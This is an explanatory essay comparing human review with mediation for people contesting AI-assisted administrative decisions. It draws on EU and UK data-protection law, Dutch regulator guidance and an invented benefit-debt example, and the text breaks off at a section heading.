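# Human review or mediation after a contested AI-assisted administrative decision

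## The two safeguards and what they should protect

Human review and mediation are two ways to settle a dispute between a person and a public authority over an administrative decision, such as the refusal of a permit or a demand to repay a benefit. In a human review, someone with power over the decision examines it again. In a mediation, a third person helps the two sides look for an outcome both can accept. Both procedures predate the current use of artificial intelligence in government, but they now also apply to decisions that software prepared or made. In *Public law litigation in the automated state*, the legal charity Public Law Project counted 55 algorithmic tools in UK administrative decision-making as of 2025.

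An AI-assisted decision is a public authority's decision made by an automated system, or by an official relying on such a system's output. Official bodies use an equally broad scope. *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (New Zealand Law Commission, 2026) includes digital technologies that merely assist a decision. *14th programme of Law Reform* (Law Commission of England and Wales, 2025) includes processes with "varying degrees of human input and oversight". The affected person is the one whose rights, money or status the decision changes.

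No known study has compared the two safeguards for AI-assisted decisions. Most of the evidence on their merits comes from ordinary administrative disputes and experiments on appeals, so applying it to AI-assisted decisions requires justification.

### How an authority reaches an AI-assisted decision

The simplest systems apply fixed rules. Programmers turn a statute into conditions and calculations, an official or the applicant enters the facts, and the program returns a result. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making Better Practice Guide* (2025), which advises Australian federal agencies, gives the example of a system that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. Such a system can go wrong if someone enters incorrect information or the programmers misread the statute. A misreading affects everyone the rule applies to.

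The Australian privacy regulator's (OAIC) *Guidelines on data matching in Australian Government administration* define data matching as bringing together at least two data sets that contain personal information and come from different sources, and comparing them to produce a match. An authority might look for people who claim housing benefit but have failed to declare an income, which is one of the purposes listed in the UK government's statutory guidance. A match is a reason to look further. Under the UK government's *Draft Code of Data Matching Practice*, the organisation uses the result to decide whether to investigate or take no action. Services Australia, the agency that pays Australian benefits, tells its staff that a data-matching intervention can lead to a decision to stop a payment, change its rate or raise a debt. Two records can disagree for innocent reasons (they may cover different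 periods, or one may be out of date), so an authority that raises a debt without investigating first is treating the disagreement as proof that the person owes money.

A learned risk score comes from machine learning, in which a program identifies patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. The score is a number or a category, such as a high risk that a claim contains an error, and officials use it to choose which files to examine or how to treat them. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the score's reliability depends on the quality of the training data, the system's design and adequate testing. A high score means that the case resembles earlier cases of a certain kind, but it does not establish that this person earned too much or left something out. An authority can also combine the techniques, so that a score selects the file, a match supplies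 the income figure and a fixed rule calculates the debt.

Any of these systems may leave more or less for an official to do. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, a comparison of national laws, Ferrari Zumbini proposes sorting decisions into human, automated and hybrid ones. A speeding fine that a camera system issues without an official is automated; a social benefit that an official grants after seeing an AI-generated score is hybrid. The difference matters legally because the UK's specific statutory right to human intervention covers only significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The affected person may find it hard to tell which kind of decision they received, because the letter looks much the same.

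The person's first chance to object can come before the authority decides. Good practice in Australia is to warn people that a decision is likely to go against them and let them respond (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021, *Designing for Contestation*). Ferrari Zumbini reports that in Austria the person must be able to suspend the automated procedure and ask for a human assessment instead. After deciding, the authority should notify the person and explain how to seek a review. An Australian entitled to appeal can also request a statement of reasons, which should set out the findings of fact, the evidence behind them and the reasoning. A review inside the agency usually comes next, then an external review, then a court.

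All of this depends on people receiving a notice they can understand. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, that some American state authorities failed to tell people about a decision, explained it inadequately or gave them too little information about appealing.

The grounds on which a person can usefully dispute a decision also depend on the technique. If the system applied a fixed rule, the person can dispute the facts or the reading of the statute. If it matched records, they can dispute whether the two records really contradict each other. A risk score is harder to dispute because it may not contain any single false statement, so it is often better to challenge the conclusion that an official drew from it. Ferrari Zumbini argues that people should be able to challenge the algorithm as well as the individual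 decision.

### Human review and the reviewer-mediator

A human review is a new examination of an authority's decision by a person with the power to confirm, change or cancel it. According to the explanatory memorandum to the Council of Europe's *Draft Recommendation Rec(2001)XX on Alternatives to Litigation* (2001), an internal review may be carried out by the body that issued the decision, a higher authority or one that the state has designated for the purpose. Some reviewers only check the first decision for faults. In a fresh review, the reviewer decides the whole case again, on both the facts and the law, and can therefore check whether the income figure entered into the computer was correct.

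A reviewer-mediator re-examines the decision and also leads a conversation between the affected person and the authority to seek a joint solution, one that both accept and the law allows. The role combines parts of two roles that the Council of Europe memorandum distinguishes. A conciliator helps the parties reach their own agreement, while a mediator proposes a solution in a non-binding opinion. The memorandum acknowledges that some countries do not make this distinction. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation Rec(2001)9* (2001), the text that governments adopted, provides for separate or joint meetings with the parties and allows the mediator to invite the authority to repeal, withdraw or modify its act.

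A reviewer-mediator can only invite the administration to change its decision, because it is the administration "which alone has the last word", in the words of the Council of Europe memorandum. A human reviewer can correct a mistake directly, while a reviewer-mediator needs the authority's agreement. However, mediation can reach outcomes that a ruling would miss. The memorandum describes neighbours who challenge a building permit because the planned building is too large, not because they oppose any building. A court that found the permit unlawful would cancel it, whereas a meeting of everyone concerned might lead to a smaller building. It is less clear how far this advantage extends to a dispute over a benefit debt, where the statute may fix the exact amount.

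Both safeguards differ from an official's check of the system's output before the authority decides. Ferrari Zumbini distinguishes human supervision during design and testing, during operation, and between the system's output and the authority's final decision. Even this last check takes place before the affected person has anything to contest, and usually without hearing from them. Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney's bill on automated decisions (2026) separates the two functions by requiring human oversight and override for high-risk decisions and, in addition, a right to review.

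There are good reasons not to let the earlier check replace the later one. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a Dutch decision-support tool that leaves the final decision on benefits to a caseworker. One participant pointed out that the public register entry could not show that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to write a justification for quality assurance colleagues whenever they depart from the recommendation. The paper then considers a hypothetical case in which a caseworker does not notice that a citizen's data are out of date, and the citizen loses a benefit despite being eligible. The case is plausible, but it does not measure how often such errors happen. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) describes a Canadian visa triage system under which officers keep their discretion but do not learn the rules by which the software sorted the applications.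 This shields their judgement from the algorithm's influence, but presumably also makes it hard for them to notice sorting errors.

An ombudsman is an independent office that investigates complaints about public administration. In its *Use of automated decision making by government consultation paper submission*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman says its purposes are to provide assurance that agencies treat people fairly and to influence "systemic improvement in government administration". Ombudsmen typically make recommendations, so like the reviewer-mediator they have to persuade, but they can look beyond the single case and need not seek an agreement in it. The two roles may become less distinct. Ferrari Zumbini imagines a special ombudsman for automated decisions who would act as an intermediary before disputes reach court, much like a reviewer-mediator backed by a public office.

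Courts give binding rulings, but often on a narrower question. In Australian judicial review, as Lyons and colleagues describe it, the court considers whether the decision-making process was lawful. It can order the original decision-maker to decide again but, unlike an external body with power to review the merits, cannot make the new decision itself. The Council of Europe treats access to a court as the ultimate guarantee behind every alternative procedure, so neither safeguard should block that access. Few disputes reach court, however. The Law Commission notes that administrative reviews settle many more social security, immigration and tax claims than courts and tribunals do, so the quality of this earlier stage matters greatly.

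### What protection consists of

Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework and found no consensus about what the ability to contest a decision is, but agreement that it exists to protect individuals. They warn that their sample, which leaned towards academics and companies, does not represent the public. The agreement on protection also settles little without specifying what individuals should be protected from.

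Human review and mediation should most obviously protect a correct outcome, meaning that the person pays what they owe and receives what the law gives them. A correct outcome may not favour the person, and a settlement based on a false figure is incorrect even if it is generous.

A person can also suffer harm while waiting for a review, even if its outcome is correct. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes how a scoring tool in Arkansas sharply cut the hours of home care that people received through Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes, until beneficiaries and legal aid groups sued. A later ruling cannot restore the care they missed. The Council of Europe memorandum mentions three ways to suspend the effects of a disputed act: automatically by law, case by case by a court, or by the authority itself where national law permits. Without suspension,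 a long wait for review prolongs the harm. Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, report record backlogs in British tribunals that hear administrative appeals, and similar trends among ombudsmen.

People also have a separate interest in voice, the chance to state their case to the person who decides, whether or not it changes the outcome. Voice is useful because the affected person often knows facts that the database lacks, but people may also care about it for its own sake. A form does not provide voice if nobody reads the statements people submit. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) therefore proposes a duty to respond to the substantial points that a person raises.

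The last aim is to protect other people from the same error. A tired official may make a mistake once, whereas a faulty rule or match repeats it in every similar case until someone changes the system. Lyons and colleagues caution that reviews of individual decisions may not reveal such faults, and suggest audits to find them. Ferrari Zumbini suggests that an authority could use system logs to notice when the software consistently rejects a certain kind of application. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that followed.

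The Law Commission has set partly similar aims for its project on administrative review: correct decisions the first time, fewer successful appeals, organisational learning and public confidence. Fewer successful appeals is an ambiguous target, though, because the number falls both when authorities make better decisions and when people give up.

### A yardstick for wrong decisions put right

The correct outcome is the easiest of these aims to put into a formula. Suppose an authority makes W decisions that are wrong to the affected person's disadvantage. People contest C of them. The reviewer or reviewer-mediator finds the error in F of the contested cases, and in K of those someone then changes the decision to correct it. The share put right is K/W, and it breaks down into three steps:

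K/W = (C/W) × (F/C) × (K/F)

In words:

share of wrong decisions put right = share contested × share of those in which the error is found × share of those in which the decision is then changed

Because each factor lies between zero and one, the result cannot exceed the smallest factor. A reviewer who catches every error in every file still does not help people who did not object. If the authority refuses to change its position, a reviewer-mediator achieves nothing by attracting more objections.

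The yardstick gives trivial and ruinous errors the same weight. It does not account for delay, the person's chance to be heard, or the effect on the next person with the same problem. It also leaves out compromises that lower a debt without anyone discovering why it was too high. Its middle factor is the hardest to observe, because a file still looks correct when the reviewer has overlooked an error in it.

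An invented case illustrates the formula. A cleaner with irregular pay receives a benefit, and a data match produces a debt of €2,400. The cleaner actually owes €600, so the authority is demanding €1,800 too much. The correct outcome is to reduce the debt to €600, not to cancel it.

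## How a human review works

The cleaner's debt is simple enough for a reviewer to recalculate by hand. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every euro earned, and the cleaner claimed it from January to June. Cleaning work brought in €12,000 over the year, but only €2,400 of it during those six months. The cleaner declared half of this, €1,200, and forgot the other half, which came from a second employer. The tax records that the authority matched against the claim contained only the yearly total. Its system divided €12,000 by twelve, assigned €1,000 to each month of the claim and compared the resulting €6,000 with the €1,200 declared:

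debt according to the system = 0.5 × (€6,000 − €1,200) = €2,400

correct debt = 0.5 × (€2,400 − €1,200) = €600

The error is treating irregular pay as if it had arrived in equal monthly amounts. The yearly total and the arithmetic are correct, so comparing the debt notice with the tax record won't reveal the error. A reviewer who asks for the payslips will see that the cleaner earned far less in those months.

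### Who has a right to a human reviewer

National administrative law usually lets people challenge a public authority's decision whether an official or a program made it. In the European Union, Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), often called the SCHUFA case after the credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union read this right as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it.

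Article 22(2) allows three exceptions: (a) the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, (b) EU or national law authorises it, or (c) the person explicitly consents. Under (a) and (c), Article 22(3) guarantees at least three rights: to have a human intervene "on the part of the controller", to put one's own side of the case and to contest the decision. The controller is the organisation responsible for the data processing, here the benefit authority. A benefit authority normally acts under a statute, which is exception (b). In that case, the GDPR requires only that the authorising law lay down "suitable measures" to protect the person.

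The CJEU relied on recital 71 of the GDPR's explanatory preamble to hold that "suitable measures" must include at least the same three rights. The measures must also oblige the controller to use appropriate statistical procedures, minimise the risk of errors, correct inaccuracies and prevent discrimination. The dispute was about a private credit score, but the court interpreted exception (b) in general terms, so this part of the judgment also applies to benefits and taxes. If a statute lets a program raise the cleaner's debt without an official, that statute must also provide for a human reviewer.

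A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and argued that its clients made the actual decisions. The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The judgment also matters because OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA if only its clients made decisions, and the lender generally would not know how the score was calculated.

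Applicants to a public authority could use the same argument if officials refuse nearly everyone with a high risk score from another body. The argument is weaker if officials use the score only to choose files and then investigate them properly. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that public bodies may make automated risk selections without specific legislation if they have examined the risk of discrimination beforehand and a meaningful human assessment follows before the selection has consequences for anyone.

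If an official does genuine work on a case before the decision, the decision falls outside Article 22, and the affected person does not get the article's special right to human intervention afterwards. They must then rely on ordinary administrative review, which may be better or worse. An official who approves every output without looking does not take the decision outside the article, because European guidelines bar organisations from avoiding it by "fabricating human involvement".

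The UK departed from this scheme when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These generally permit solely automated decisions but restrict those that use sensitive data, such as health records. An authority that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must tell the person about it and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These duties apply whether the decision is based on contract, consent or statute, so UK law does not have the gap that the CJEU had to fill. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling.

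EU law may change too. The European Commission proposed GDPR amendments that would weaken Article 22, but an early compromise text among member states dropped that change, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations. The governments announced their common position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that three-way negotiations between the EU institutions would follow. The existing Article 22 stays in force in the meantime.

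### From the request to the court

A review starts with a request, and how good the request is depends on what the authority has disclosed. The cleaner can object to the averaging only if the notice includes the monthly figures. The law firm Hogan Lovells summarises the Dutch regulator's position in *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*. Under the draft, an explanation should enable people to check the data and then use their rights to human intervention and to challenge the decision. Someone who cannot identify the fault should still get a review, because a statement such as "I did not earn this much in those months" is enough to show the reviewer which fact is in dispute.

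The reviewer then assembles the file. Much of the practical advice on this comes from *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), a consultation draft from March of that year. The regulator wrote it mainly for officials who step in before a decision, but considers the same elements relevant afterwards. Some respondents asked about intervention after a decision, according to the regulator's summary of the responses, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). The Dutch government announced the final version in Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), warning that intervention should not be merely symbolic.

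The draft's main requirement for the file is that the assessor consider all relevant data, including information that the algorithm never processed. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* confirms that the final text kept this requirement. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary amount look like a sign of fraud, and an empty address field may belong to someone whose address is confidential for their protection. Sometimes the assessor has to contact the person to clear this up, although Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that a request for more information can itself be a burden.

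Next, the reviewer needs to see the system's inputs, its output and how the inputs led to the output. This is usually feasible when the system applies a fixed rule. It is harder with machine learning, because an output may draw on hundreds or thousands of data points, more than a person can take in. But a risk score of 0.5 alone means little to a reviewer who does not know what produced it or how it compares with other scores.

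The order of the information also matters because people tend to hold on to the first figure they see, an effect called anchoring. A reviewer who opens the file at a red fraud warning is likely to start from suspicion. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests testing whether assessors have enough room for their own judgement by asking them to make several decisions before the algorithm provides any input. A reviewer could do this routinely, working out the cleaner's debt from the payslips before looking at the €2,400.

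The hearing is the least certain step because Article 22 guarantees the chance to express a point of view but does not require a meeting. An authority may therefore accept only a written statement, which may be enough for a disputed date but is less suitable if the reviewer does not yet know what to ask. The Dutch draft describes how a civil servant might once have discussed a family's finances at their home, whereas both sides now depend on an online form that can be too simple for the family's situation. In the cleaner's case, a phone call would probably reveal the second employer faster than an exchange of letters.

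If the reviewer then changes the decision, the authority also has to correct its records, or automatic collection may continue with the old amount. In one of the Dutch examples, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has shown the manager how to change the entry.

The reviewer should also give reasons that respond to the objection, though the law is less clear on this point. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision, but the CJEU did not include one when it listed the minimum rights that an authorising statute must provide. Article 15(1)(h) separately entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision.

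Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation. It applies when an authority bases a significant decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess eligibility for essential public benefits, and the person affected considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

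It is debatable when this right starts to apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* records that an amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, which suggests that it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only systems classified as high-risk, and if the classification rules take effect only in December 2027, it may not cover any system before then. Until a court or the legislature settles this, people are safer relying on the GDPR and national law. Article 86 would probably not help the cleaner anyway, because the Act does not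 count software as AI if it only executes rules written by people.

If the reviewer confirms the decision, the person can take it to a tribunal or court. Some legal systems require an internal review first, as France does in certain disputes. Separately, under data protection law, the person can complain to the regulator and challenge its answer in court. OQ made such a complaint in October 2018. The regulator in Hesse rejected it in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. National courts must review the regulator's decision in full, but that decision concerns the handling of personal data, so a complaint would not by itself reduce a debt from €2,400 to €600.

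### Fresh review or a check for faults

Two reviewers can follow all of these steps and still reach different results because they ask different questions. A reviewer who only checks for faults might ask whether the match concerns the right person, whether the formula is current and whether the notice went out. This is quick and requires little new evidence, but the reviewer finds only the kinds of fault they look for. A reviewer checking data entry and arithmetic would miss the fault in the cleaner's debt unless they also checked whether the income belonged to the months of the claim.

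In a fresh review, the reviewer asks what the cleaner earned in each month and how the statute treats that income. Because the reviewer establishes the facts independently, they do not have to discover why the system went wrong. This is a considerable advantage with learned risk scores, since the reviewer can correct a result even when nobody in the office understands the model. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens observes that an assessor without insight into an algorithm would essentially have to re-evaluate the entire process, and it treats this as a reason to train assessors better. The affected person, however, wants the entire process re-evaluated.

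Fresh review has drawbacks. It takes longer and requires more from the person, who may no longer have the payslips. It can also reveal facts that count against them, such as the cleaner's undeclared second job, and depending on national law, the reviewer may be able to increase a debt. A reviewer who only recalculates may also not check whether the authority was allowed to match these records or automate the decision. It would make sense to establish the correct outcome first, then examine the original decision to find out why it differed.

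The GDPR guarantees human intervention and a right to contest the decision, but it does not expressly require the reviewer to decide every fact again. Someone who wants a fresh review has to find that right in national administrative law.

### A reviewer inside or outside the authority

The GDPR guarantees human intervention "on the part of the controller", which means that the authority provides the reviewer. This is practical because an insider can open the systems, ask the colleague who handled the case and change the record the same day.

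An insider may also share the authority's interests. The Dutch draft gives the example of an intermediary that assesses insurance claims and instructs its assessors not to favour policyholders too often. A benefit authority with a savings target could put similar pressure on its reviewers, even without a written instruction. A more ordinary problem is that internal reviewers usually have to follow the same guidance as the original decision-makers, so if it prescribes averaging, even an honest and careful reviewer will average again.

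An external tribunal can reject the authority's reading of the statute. But it has to get the data and the system's logic from the authority, which may in turn depend on a supplier, and the SCHUFA case shows that an organisation can rely on a score it cannot explain. Without that access, even an independent tribunal has to rely on the authority's account of its own system. For the cleaner, an internal reviewer is probably the better choice if the averaging was a shortcut that the reviewer can correct using the payslips, but the cleaner needs an external reviewer if it was official policy.

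### What the reviewer must know, consider and be able to change

European law leaves the reviewer's job largely undefined, but a Californian rule for private businesses is much more exact. According to the compliance website myctrl.tools, section 7221(b)(1)(A) requires a business to designate a human reviewer to analyse the output of its automated decision-making technology and any other information relevant to changing the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use that output. They must consider what the consumer submits in support of the appeal and may consult other sources. They must also have the authority to change the decision based on their analysis.

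The rule does not bind benefit offices, but a legislature could adopt its wording for them almost unchanged. Each duty addresses a different way a review can fail. A reviewer who does not understand the output cannot tell that €1,000 a month is an average and not a record of payments. If the reviewer does not have to read the payslips, the cleaner's objection may have no effect. A reviewer without authority over the result can find the error and still have to pass the case to someone who prefers the original figure.

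The Californian wording does not mention time or expressly require a fresh review. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens does address time. It declines to set a fixed number of minutes, because the right amount depends on the decision, but warns against daily quotas that leave assessors too little time. For cases that demand more expertise than one person has, it proposes a team of specialists on the algorithm and the people who decide about the individual.

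### The cleaner's case under a good review and a nominal one

In a good review, the cleaner writes that most of the year's work came after June and attaches payslips. The reviewer opens the calculation, sees €1,000 in every month and recognises that this is an average. The payslips from January to June add up to €2,400, of which the cleaner declared €1,200. The reviewer calls to ask about the rest, and the cleaner says they thought the second employer had reported it. The reviewer halves the undeclared €1,200, replaces the debt with one of €600 and corrects the amount in the collection system. The new decision sets out the monthly pay, why the reviewer rejected the average, why €600 is still due and the deadline for going to court.

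A nominal review starts with the same letter and payslips, but the reviewer works from a single screen that shows the yearly income, the supposed undeclared income of €4,800 and the debt. The payslips are in a document system that the reviewer cannot open. The yearly income matches the tax record, and the €2,400 debt is correctly calculated as half of €4,800. The reviewer could cancel the debt but not change the amount, and cancelling it would be wrong because the cleaner does owe something. So the reviewer confirms the decision, and the cleaner receives a letter saying that a member of staff has examined the case.

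Everything this reviewer checked was correct. The formula for wrong decisions put right counts the case among those contested (C) but not among those in which someone finds the error (F). The authority can still record a completed human review, and its statistics will count the decision as upheld.

### Koulu's objection

In *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, legal scholar Riikka Koulu (2020) argues that human oversight of this kind appeals to lawmakers because it is easy to implement and observe. If they ignore its limits, she warns, it can become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies the use of algorithms while failing to protect fundamental rights.

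Koulu's objection goes beyond careless reviewers. Law relies on human decision-makers to use discretion, so that they can fit a general rule to particular circumstances and prevent gross injustice, and to make people feel heard. A person who merely supervises a machine may do neither. Koulu also takes up the philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy's suggestion that the apparent inefficiencies of court procedure give decision-makers time to think. A review process designed to clear as many objections as possible would remove that time. Koulu argues from legal theory and policy, mostly from the judge's perspective, so she identifies a danger but does not measure how many reviews are empty.

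One reply is that the law can specify what the human must do. Under the Californian duties, the nominal reviewer would have had to read the payslips and understand the average. Courts can also enforce such duties. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites an Austrian ruling that a controller must train and instruct its evaluators not to adopt the algorithm's results uncritically.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into categories. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidance and organisational pressure often kept them from intervening effectively, according to *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, law firm Simmons & Simmons' summary of a report by the EU's data protection supervisor. The Dutch draft adds that staff learned from a handbook that the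 system recorded every change, and that they rarely departed from its result for fear of punishment. These advisers were making initial classifications. A reviewer with an objection and payslips to consider, however, has more reason to look closely, though they may work under the same pressures.

Koulu's objection is therefore strong against a right that promises only a human reviewer, but weaker if the right also specifies the reviewer's access, competence, time and power. Even then, the authority has to find out whether its reviewers use that power. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests tracking how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output and occasionally giving them deliberately wrong results to see whether they notice. It also cautions that such monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm. An authority that monitors its reviewers would have to make clear that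 it is testing the procedure and that it will not punish them for mistakes they make when overruling the system in good faith.

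## How a reviewer-mediator works

A reviewer-mediator cannot correct the cleaner's debt alone, so a lot depends on the conversation with the authority. That conversation can cover matters that a ruling usually leaves out, such as how quickly the cleaner has to pay, and it may bring out facts that are in neither the database nor the letter of objection.

### Helping, assessing and deciding

People who mediate between citizens and authorities have very different powers. A facilitative mediator helps the two sides talk and leaves them to decide the merits. In the cleaner's case, the mediator would make sure that the official explains the €2,400 and that the cleaner can respond, but would not check the calculation. If neither side realises that the monthly amounts are averages, they can have a fair and friendly discussion and still miss the error. The conciliator in the Council of Europe memorandum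 has this role, and can only record at the end whether the parties agree.

An evaluative mediator also studies the file and gives the parties an opinion on it. The mediator might say that the averaging looks wrong and propose recalculating the debt from the payslips. The authority can ignore the proposal, but the memorandum points out that an official recommendation carries weight and may lead the parties to accept it. A reviewer-mediator does at least this, because the role includes re-examining the decision.

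Some mediators can also decide the case if the talks fail. Boussard and Salem (2022), in *State of play of the practice of mediation in administrative disputes*, collected questionnaire answers from 33 Council of Europe member states. They report that in Norway the judge who hears the merits may also conduct the mediation. In Luxembourg no statute provides for mediation, but judges of the Administrative Court meet the parties at the site of a planning or environmental dispute and try to settle it. Before March 2020, the judges attempted a settlement in roughly 10 to 15% of registered cases. A mediator who can decide the case prevents a deadlock, which matters to someone waiting for a benefit, but people may speak less freely to someone who could later rule on their case.

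Boussard and Salem count a procedure as mediation only if a third person, independent of both sides, helps an authority and a private person end their dispute by agreement. They warn that misusing the word can discredit the process. A benefit authority official who rings the cleaner is not independent, even if they listen well. That official can still be a reviewer-mediator in the sense used here, but the cleaner should know that the official works for the authority.

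### From intake to the record

Mediation starts when the parties ask for it, a judge proposes it or a statute requires it. At intake, the reviewer-mediator collects the decision, the objection and the supporting documents. For an AI-assisted decision, these should include the system's inputs and the calculation or score it produced.

The reviewer-mediator also needs to know what the authority's representative is authorised to agree to. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation Rec(2001)9 on alternatives to litigation between administrative authorities and private parties* (2001) asks governments to give officials who negotiate settlements sufficient power to compromise. In practice, many of the people who answered Boussard and Salem complained that the rules are vague about how far an authority can compromise. Some feared financial or disciplinary sanctions, and an official in that position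 is safer defending the computer's figure.

The reviewer-mediator may then speak to each side alone, and the Council of Europe memorandum treats these talks as confidential. The president of the administrative court in Strasbourg told Boussard and Salem about a public employee who had suffered harassment and found it easier to explain this to a mediator alone, whereas a judge would have required proof. The cleaner might likewise mention the second employer for the first time. The authority needs this information to correct the debt, but it also shows that the cleaner declared too little, so the reviewer-mediator should agree with the cleaner what to pass on. Separate talks can also help the official, who may admit to not understanding the calculation, which few officials would do in front of the person who owes the money.

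In the joint conversation, the official explains how the authority arrived at its figure and the affected person responds. According to the memorandum, court proceedings harden positions because the administration does not want to appear in the wrong before the judge or the citizen. A private meeting makes it easier to admit a mistake. But someone still has to ask the right question, such as "Which document shows €1,000 for February?", which would quickly expose the averaging.

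Next, the parties write down the facts they both accept. They may accept a figure because a payslip proves it or because both are tired of arguing, and the list should give the reason.

Once the facts are clear, the parties can consider possible outcomes without committing to any. These might include a recalculated debt, a short wait for missing documents, instalments, or leaving the decision as it is. The reviewer-mediator should check that the statute allows each one before anyone becomes attached to it. Withdrawing an offer because the legal department objects will probably do more damage than never making it.

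If the parties agree, they can sign a contract, or the authority can withdraw or change its decision. For a benefit debt, a changed decision is probably better, since it gives the collection office a new figure and the person a decision they can appeal. The record should contain each month's income and the calculation as well as the final amount. The Council of Europe drafters discussed whether a successful mediation could replace the authority's reasons, but decided not to mention the idea because a mediation does not bind third parties.

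If the talks fail, the original decision stands and the person can still seek a review or go to court. Under the Recommendation, mediation should in principle pause the deadline for going to court. Failed talks may still have narrowed the dispute to one question, such as which months the income belongs to. A person who has spoken openly needs to know whether the authority can use what they said, which the Recommendation leaves to national rules. The Recommendation is not binding on governments, and it may not be well known. French judges who mediate every day told Boussard and Salem that they were unaware of it.

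### What the parties can lawfully agree

A public authority cannot bargain as freely as a private creditor. According to the Council of Europe, it may not use a settlement to disregard its obligations unless the law provides otherwise. Much is still negotiable within that limit.

The facts matter most. The parties can agree on what the cleaner earned each month, on what evidence to accept if the payslips are missing, and on an estimate if the statute allows one. If a high risk score led to a refusal, they can agree that an official will decide from the documents and disregard the score.

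The parties can also discuss how the authority should use any discretion the statute gives it. For example, the authority could reduce the cleaner's correct debt of €600 only if a rule allows it to waive debts in cases of hardship. Payment terms are usually easier to change, since a later start or smaller instalments do not affect how much the person owes. The authority can also apologise or help the person with a new application, perhaps for a benefit they did not know about.

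A fixed entitlement is not open to negotiation. If the law grants someone €900 a month, the authority may not pay €700, even if the person would accept less to get the money sooner. This also protects the person, because people who urgently need money are badly placed to bargain. An agreement also cannot give a benefit to someone the statute excludes, or allow a building that planning law forbids.

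Countries differ on whether an authority may pay money it does not owe. According to the Council of Europe memorandum, an ombudsman in a common law country can persuade an authority to make a voluntary payment as compensation for a wrong, while courts in some other countries treat such settlements as void. A legislature can also allow authorities to negotiate more. The memorandum describes an Italian law that let the tax authorities negotiate the additional amount with someone who had paid too little tax. Nobody could then challenge the resulting decision in court.

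The parties may have enough to discuss even where the law fixes the amount. Belgium's tax conciliation service reached agreement in 1,686 of its 2,498 conciliations in 2020, about two thirds, according to figures that Boussard and Salem cite. In some of those cases the tax office may have accepted new evidence, and in others the taxpayer may have accepted the bill, but the totals do not separate the two.

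The difficult cases lie between fact and law. A figure somewhere in the middle may be the best finding available if the payslips are gone for good. But if they exist and nobody has asked for them, that figure is a guess, and a debt calculated from it under the statutory formula appears lawful but is not.

### The Dutch telephone call

In the Netherlands, mediation skills have become part of how authorities ordinarily handle objections. Under the General Administrative Law Act, people usually have to object to the authority that made the decision before they can go to court. The authority must generally offer them a hearing, reconsider the decision in light of the objection and replace it if necessary. Since the late 2000s, the interior ministry has encouraged authorities to begin this procedure with a telephone call.

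The official who handles the objection phones the person soon after receiving it, asks what the problem is and discusses how to deal with it. The call requires fairly modest mediation skills: listening, summarising, asking open questions and not defending the decision too early. The official may learn that the person wants an explanation, that a document is missing or that the authority has made an obvious mistake. The official can then correct the decision, arrange a meeting or continue with the formal hearing.

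Boussard and Salem leave this call out of their account of Dutch mediation, which covers a commission of procurement experts and court-directed settlement talks. The omission fits their insistence on an independent third person. But for the cleaner, the call has an advantage over a separate mediation scheme, because the same authority still has to reconsider the decision if the call doesn't resolve the dispute.

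The process is weakest when the cleaner withdraws the objection, because the authority then no longer has to reconsider the debt and may never look at the monthly averages. If the authority counts every withdrawn objection as a success, it cannot tell whether it corrected the debt or a friendly official convinced the cleaner that €2,400 was right. The same doubt arises in France, where most of the successful mediations at the public employment agency in 2020 left the decision unchanged.

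### Conferences and conciliation in Australia

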